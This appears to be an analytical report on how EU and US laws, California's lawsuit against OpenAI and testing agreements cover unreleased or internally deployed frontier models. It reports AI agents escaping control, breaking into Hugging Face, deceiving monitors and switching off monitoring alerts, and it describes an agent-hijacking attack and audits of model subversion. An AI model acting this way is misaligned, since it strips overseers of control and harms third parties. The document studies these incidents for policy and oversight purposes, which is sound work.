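Under the EU AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity is a "deployer", including a developer whose engineers use its own coding agent. But the Act's main duties for frontier models fall on providers and generally depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the market.

"Making available on the market" means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. "Placing on the market" means doing so for the first time. A free trial for one German company can therefore count as placing a model on the market, but supplying it only to customers in the United States does not, however many there are.

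"Putting into service" looks more relevant to internal deployment. It means supplying an AI system for first use for its intended purpose, either to whoever will use it or for the provider's own use in the EU. The definition covers AI systems but not models, while frontier developers' main duties, such as testing for systemic risk and protecting the weights, apply to the model. A company that puts a coding agent into service for its own staff therefore does not clearly trigger the duties for the agent's underlying model.

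The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A second exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A commercial developer would struggle to use it for a model that writes its product code, because "solely" rules out ordinary business use.

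#### Does the Act reach a model that never leaves the company?

Most of the dispute is about recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that courts use to interpret its articles. According to recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

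Supporters of a broad reading point out that this exemption would be unnecessary if internal use were always outside the Act. They argue that because legislators attached conditions to the exemption, internal use that doesn't meet those conditions should be covered. The European Commission took this view in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

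The recital also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A coding agent for the provider's employees in Dublin could qualify. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks from a model's development and use, as well as from its sale. That duty would be hard to fulfil if a provider could ignore risks that arise before launch.

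On a narrow reading, the articles matter more than the recital. An article defines placing on the market as supply for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that uses its own model has not supplied it to anyone. EU courts do not let a recital create a duty that the articles lack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

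If a Californian company uses a model only in California, it is also hard to identify anything it has put on the EU market, even if the model helps build a later product for European customers. The "essential" condition is demanding too, because Anthropic sold Claude before Model 2 existed and could presumably keep selling it without Model 2.

The broad reading is strongest for a model that helps run a service for Europeans, such as one that reviews their requests or decides which accounts to block, and much weaker for a model that speeds up research in San Francisco. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, Model 2 does the research kind of work, so the Act probably does not apply to it in its own right.

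The law might cover Model 2 through a related model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. If OpenAI built the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the same run as GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling, the two count as one model, and OpenAI's duties cover the unreleased version too. The same would be true of Model 2 if it shares an initial training run with any model Anthropic sells in Europe, but Anthropic has not said whether it does.

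#### When a company's intentions matter

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty to notify can therefore arise well before training ends.

But the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market. A company that never intends to sell a model could argue that it is not a provider and has no duty to notify anyone, though it would lose that argument if it later changed its mind. A company that plans a launch has a weaker excuse for waiting to notify. Stating that a model is not for release could therefore have legal consequences in Europe that it lacks in California, where the framework and internal-use duties apply whatever the company plans.

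#### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Its safety and security chapter places the heaviest demands on companies before a release.

A signatory must adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. During development, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or more users get access. Before launch, it completes a full assessment of systemic risks, normally with independent outside evaluators, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it should not go ahead.

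The signatory then gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Unlike a system card, the report does not go to the public.

Under the code, signatories should also decide whether risks are acceptable before they continue developing or using a model. Together with the trigger points, this comes closer to regulating internal deployment than the Act's articles do. But the code explains how to fulfil duties under the Act and cannot extend them. If the Act does not cover a model that a company never markets, a signatory can argue that the code does not cover it either.

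### One model under four laws

Suppose a San Francisco developer with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Engineers in New York, Chicago and Dublin also work on it, and the company has signed the EU code. The year is 2028, so all the state duties are in force.

While the company is training and testing the model, it has not deployed it under any of the three states' laws. Once training passes 10^26 operations, the company's framework still has to cover the model's security and risks. The unfinished model is not a frontier model before that point, although the company is already a frontier developer. New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement at this stage because the company is developing the model partly in those states. In the EU, the exclusion for research and testing applies, but the company has to notify the Commission if it plans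 to sell the model there.

Next, staff start writing product code with the model. The states still do not treat this as deployment. If the use is extensive, the company has to review the risks as its framework describes, and it sends the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, the answer depends on recital 97 and on how the engineers in Dublin use the model. If they use it to keep a European service running, that may count as deployment.

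Neither California nor New York defines "third party," so it is unclear whether contractors count. If contractors rate the model's answers for use in training, the exception for development applies even if they are third parties. Roughly 50,000 vendor workers did this kind of work for Anthropic, so a model can have more outside users than many commercial products without being deployed. The exception does not apply if contractors use the model to write ordinary software, so in that case it matters whether they are third parties. A freelancer who works under the company's direction resembles an employee, while an outside firm that uses the model in its own business looks like a customer.

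It is also unclear whether the exception applies when contractors use the model to build its successor. The exception covers access for developing "the frontier model", which most naturally means the model that the third party receives. On that reading, work on the next model would fall outside the exception.

Giving the model to fifty partner firms for their own work is deployment in all three states, whatever the company calls the programme. The company must publish a transparency report, even if it describes the model as a research preview, unless the firms' primary purpose is to evaluate the model. Under EU law, the company places the model on the market if it supplies even one partner for use in the EU, but partners that use the model only in America don't count.

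When the company sells the model to everyone, its legal position in the three states hardly changes, because it has already deployed the model and published the report. It must publish a new one only if it has substantially modified the model. The EU duties begin at this point if none of the earlier partners were in Europe.

| Duty | Training and testing | Staff coding | Contractors | Fifty partner firms | The public |
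|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework covers the model (three states) | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments (three states) | Unclear whether testing is "internal use" | Yes | Probably, if they do the company's work | Yes, for continued staff use | Yes, for continued staff use |
| Reports of critical safety incidents (three states) | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
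| Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit of the company (Illinois) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report (three states) | No | No | No for training work; otherwise unclear | Yes | Already published; a new one after a substantial change |
| Notice to the Commission (EU) | Yes, if a European launch is planned; otherwise unclear | Same | Same | Yes, if any firm gets it for use in the EU | Yes, if on sale in the EU |
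| Duties for models with systemic risk (EU) | Mostly no | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if any firm gets it for use in the EU | Yes, if on sale in the EU |
| Model Report (EU code) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if any firm gets it for use in the EU | Yes, if on sale in the EU |

Under the American laws, a model is deployed when the first outsider gets it to use for its own purposes. This comes before general availability, which companies and journalists usually treat as the important moment. Keeping a model in limited release, even for a year, therefore does not exempt a company from the transparency report. A company that keeps the model to itself is exempt and answers mainly to officials who receive confidential summaries.

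This gives companies some incentive to keep a model internal, but probably a small one, because a developer that already writes system cards can produce a transparency report with little extra work.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The case tests whether older, general laws apply to what a company does with a model before release. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta brought neither claim directly under SB 53.

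The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

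A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing created such a danger, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing in this way. This claim may be harder to prove than the first, because the known victims are particular organisations. Bonta is relying partly on harm that could happen in the future. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) mentions attacks on power grids and hospitals among the crises that Bonta's office wants to prevent.

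California's case against OpenAI centres on conduct before release, and the state's theory does not depend on whether anyone could buy the models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta writes that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat, deceive monitors and attack third parties. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a further charge from the filing, "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight".

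The complaint also covers internal deployment. Bonta cites an OpenAI report from early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This is closer than the Hugging Face attack to the kind of deception that SB 53 makes reportable. Incident reports are confidential, so it is not known whether OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services.

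The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One incident in the complaint, from June, involved non-public data from Australian government websites.

Bonta has not publicly explained why he brought no separate claim under SB 53. One possible reason is that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. SB 53 allows much larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 per violation that the state is now seeking from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, OpenAI's two named entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The court could count violations differently, but money is probably not the main purpose of the lawsuit.

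More importantly, the state has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order requiring these changes would regulate research use directly, whereas SB 53 does so only through the company's own framework. SB 53 does not prevent such an order, because its duties add to those under other laws.

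OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's own break-ins support this factual claim, but a problem being common to the industry is not by itself a legal defence. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as a "smattering of publicly available information", while OpenAI told reporters that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

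Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, had already sued OpenAI over the same attack at the end of September. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime statute, which prohibits intentionally accessing computers and obtaining information from them without authorisation. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group does not claim to have been hacked and is relying on the Unfair Competition Law for its right to sue. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The statute's intent requirement is an obvious difficulty, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state can avoid some of that difficulty by focusing on what OpenAI told the public and how it ran its tests.

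Even if OpenAI wins, the state's case could reveal information that disclosure rules have not. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could give a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

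## Government and independent testing of unreleased models

Testing agreements let officials and outside experts examine a model before its release, a practice known as pre-deployment evaluation. Governments and companies wrote most of these agreements for models that would be released, so it is unclear how they apply to a model that its developer never plans to release.

### The American agreements

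The US government announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, was in charge. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up a framework for giving the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

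By September 2025 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its first two agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations of models "before they are publicly available" and further assessment after deployment. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers can't see what a model could have done if a filter blocks the request. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

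The stated purpose of the testing narrowed between the two announcements. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks in general and how to reduce them, while in 2026 it emphasised national security and international competition in AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The 2026 description clearly covers a model that can help design a weapon. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it oversteps its instructions, a risk that fits the 2024 description better.

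OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) notes that these agreements are voluntary. Neither NIST announcement mentions a penalty for a developer that declines to share a particular model.

### The August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second voluntary route into government testing. The order directs officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

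The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner. The 30 days come before a limited release, whereas the 2024 wording refers to public release. If the framework had existed in April, officials could have had access to Claude Mythos Preview up to 30 days before the companies in Project Glasswing.

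The order allows a maximum of 30 days of access, so a single day would satisfy its wording. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. By its own terms, the order also creates no authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release, so a developer can legally refuse to take part.

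Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported an official's confirmation that the framework was finished by its August deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. It adds that, judging from press leaks, the framework seems to omit many of the main concerns about AI safety.

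The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, was suing for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the group asked the court to make agencies process its requests quickly. It reached an agreement with the administration that month. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still not public at that point, three months after officials finished it.

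Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might use a published threshold to identify which models are worth stealing. Neither concern explains why the public can't know how long testers get, who chooses the trusted partners or what happens when a model does badly.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* objects that outsiders do not know how the government will decide which models it approves. Officially, there is no approval process. But in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After those events, a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

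### From CAISI to CAISSI

On 29 September Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

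CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. In June Gizmodo still said that the centre's work included informing the public about models' capabilities, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. The lack of reports matters more for unreleased models than for commercial ones, which independent researchers can pay to access and test themselves. A government test may be the only outside check on a model that stays in the company.

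Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

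Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISSI could become both better funded and less candid. If it began publishing again and included results that were awkward for American companies, the public would have some evidence of its independence.

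### Does a model with no planned release ever come due?

A promise to give testers access "before release" doesn't make clear when, if ever, a developer must share a model it doesn't plan to release. Under the published American wording, the answer differs between models that only selected partners can use and models that stay inside the company.

| Arrangement | Published wording on timing | Model for selected partners | Model that stays inside the company |
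|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 agreements | "prior to and following their public release" | Unclear, since limited release may not be "public" | Due only on a broad reading |
| CAISI's 2026 agreements | "before they are publicly available", and after deployment | Open to testing while the public cannot use it | Open to testing, but no date by which access is due |
| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Covered if the developer takes part and the model passes the hacking threshold | The developer can ask for an assessment, but the 30 days never begin |

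On a narrow reading, a developer owes access only if it plans to release the model. This fits the agreements' origin in a concern about what happens when the public gets a powerful new model, and developers' practice of scheduling outside tests around a launch. The narrow reading also gives the promise a deadline. If "prior to public release" meant any time before a launch that may never happen, a company could always say it would provide access later, and nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

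On a broad reading, the 2024 wording covers a model both before and after any release. NIST applied the promise to "major new models" and did not say they must be intended for sale. The main national security concerns, such as theft and attacks during tests, also arise before release. CAISI's practice gives this reading some support. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST said some were of state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased".

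CAISI evidently tests models before the public can use them, but this doesn't show that it tests models whose developers intend to keep them in-house. A model that is unreleased in May can go on sale in June. Mythos Preview was not generally available in May, although dozens of organisations were using it.

The broad reading is probably right about what the agreements allow, and the narrow reading is probably right about what they require of a company. Anthropic could have given CAISI access to Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use, under its agreement, but it is hard to name a date by which it had to. Even on the broad reading, Anthropic could have argued that a model only slightly more capable than Mythos 5 was not a "major" new one.

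Under the June order, Anthropic could have asked whether Model 2 was a covered frontier model. The threshold is classified, but the answer might well have been yes, given how well Anthropic's other models of that class find and exploit software flaws. Even so, the order's 30 days are counted back from a release to partners, and Model 2 had none. Anthropic's promise of expanded early access for government partners, made when the government lifted its export controls, may be broader, because it could cover a model with no launch date.

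The public statements do not show whether a government tested Model 2. CAISI did not name the unreleased models it had evaluated by May, and Anthropic disclosed Model 2 only in August. In the autumn, METR studied the model's effect on Anthropic's research, but METR is a private non-profit and got access through a separate arrangement.

Future agreements could avoid the problem by giving testers access on a different trigger, such as a fixed schedule or the start of large-scale internal use. The June order partly addresses the problem by letting officials assess a model "under development", but only if the developer asks first.

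### How Britain lost and regained early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express says they give the institute access to models "before deployment", a phrase with the same ambiguity. If deployment includes a company's own use, AISI should get a model before the company's staff start working with it. If deployment means only a launch, AISI may never be due a model like Model 2.

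Under this arrangement, AISI tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, before the model went on sale. In September the arrangement stopped working for at least some models. AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The release was limited, so selected American customers could presumably use the model while the British government's testers could not. It is unclear from AISI's statement, as reported, whether Anthropic or the US government decided to exclude organisations outside the United States.

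On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to produce the framework documents. Neither company confirmed the report to Kelly.

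A senior US official defended the request, telling Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Either American testers finished with Fable 5 early enough for AISI to examine it before its June launch, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

AISI could presumably still use Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale. But it would have lost the chance to find faults before the public did, and customers don't get versions with the safeguards switched off.

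On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had already given Argon to selected cyber defenders and was about to offer it to paying customers, so AISI was testing it after limited release had begun but before general availability.

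Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, but Narayan acknowledged the underlying weakness. He told reporters that a country which depends on technology made by others has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

No law appears to have changed during this episode. AISI's agreements were with the companies and did not bind the US government, which had far more power over them than Britain did. The US request was also informal, but a developer that needs export licences and government contracts has good reason to comply.

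A British law requiring tests before sale would have given AISI a stronger claim to test Opus 5.5, because Anthropic wants British customers. The law would help AISI much less with a model that Anthropic uses only in California, because Britain could not threaten to block sales of a model that Anthropic isn't trying to sell in Britain.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Some of the newest arrangements do not depend on a launch. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls "embedded assessors". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", so even these can cover unreleased models.

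The four firms have different tasks and access, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses whom it may interview and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
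| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", which OpenAI has not defined publicly | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing outside the approved list |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

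Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat its developer's controls. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A test before launch would miss the period of internal use, which the third claim covers.

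Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

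#### How far the access goes

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic announced a similar programme. The November terms are much narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

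An approved list of interviewees seriously restricts an investigation. An employee who has noticed something wrong may not be on the list, and if they approach Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This will deter some employees from speaking to Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

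Mowshowitz praises the programme's choice of partners and the value of the investigations, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair. For an unreleased model, Apollo's terms are better than a right to test before launch, because they cover training and internal use. But OpenAI chooses the models, so it could leave out the one that worries its staff most.

METR suggested in an October proposal that outside experts should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the company's training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than this.

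### The White House Accord and incident reports

OpenAI linked the November programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed on 29 September. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, these are:

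1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The Accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover a model that the company never releases. This is the Accord's main advantage over a promise to test before release. However, the outside auditor assesses the company's controls and does not necessarily test any particular model, so a company could satisfy the Accord without letting an outsider test its strongest model.

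The Accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor and sets no testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies do not have to publish their audit results. Illinois law will require audits from 2028 at the earliest, so the Accord could bring outside checks sooner, but nobody can enforce it. The administration had not said by early November how it would monitor compliance.

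Federal officials have used firmer language about incidents. According to The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The article gives the statement one sentence and cites no law. "Must" suggests a legal duty, but federal officials generally can't punish a private company for failing to report unless a statute authorizes it. The June executive order doesn't require developers to report incidents, and the Accord carries no penalties.

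The one-sentence account also leaves the scope unclear. The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious example of an incident to report, but it involved a model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so a federal rule limited to products would not cover a similar case. For now, California's 15-day deadline has a clearer legal basis, though the state defines reportable incidents narrowly.

### What early access is worth

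CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is a good example of the benefits. OpenAI gave the centre early access to the agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and CAISI's team used the time to learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked useless to an attacker at first, but the team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

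Early access helped the testers here by giving them knowledge that an ordinary user would have lacked, but they found the flaws only after launch, in the version that customers already had. If a model were never released, early access would be their only chance to test it.

Outside testers can also notice problems that a company would rather not see. OpenAI describes their work as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hopes to find. Outside testing is especially useful for internal models, because they have no customers to complain about faults.

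#### Leaks and accidents

Each outside tester adds another way for secrets to leak. Anyone who breaks into a tester's systems might learn what an unreleased model can do, or get to use it without filters, as CAISI's staff often do. To guard against this, the June order allows for confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure requirements, as well as precautions against insiders. The risk is lower when testers use the model on the developer's own machines, because they then have no weights that could be stolen.

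Tests can also cause harm directly. In August OpenAI disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations of its models by two outside testers. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and the cyber filters were off. At Irregular, a commercial testing firm, a setup mistake let models reach the public internet from tests that should have been isolated. The same conditions led to break-ins from developers' own tests. Outside testers therefore need containment as good as a developer's, and in 2026 even developers' containment often failed.

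#### Dependence on the developer

The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using their services. An organisation that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody puts pressure on it.

Outside testers depend more on the developer as models work for longer by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent may book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by examining every step. When a developer runs an agent internally, the developer holds the record of those steps. Permission to use the model is then less useful to testers than permission to read its logs, but most published promises about government testing mention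 only the model.

#### Too few people

CAISI has $10 million to test models from at least five large developers, each of which releases several a year. Britain's institute has roughly $80 million, according to a comparison by the Associated Press, but it depends on foreign companies for nearly everything it tests.

Private evaluators are also short of time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More staff would help, but a person can't read tens of thousands of messages in a week, so even well-funded evaluators will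 probably have to rely on AI for some of this work.

#### Findings that nobody publishes

A confidential test can still be useful if the developer fixes the problems the tester found. But the public cannot learn from it, and other developers may repeat the same mistakes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

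Much of the detail has to stay secret. A report that describes how to get past a safeguard would help attackers, and a company can fairly protect its training methods. The model's name, the test dates and the tester's overall conclusion are usually much less sensitive. When CAISI disclosed that it had tested unreleased models, it withheld even their names. Apollo's terms are better on disclosure because they at least let Apollo explain in its reports how redactions affect the conclusions and which questions it could not answer.
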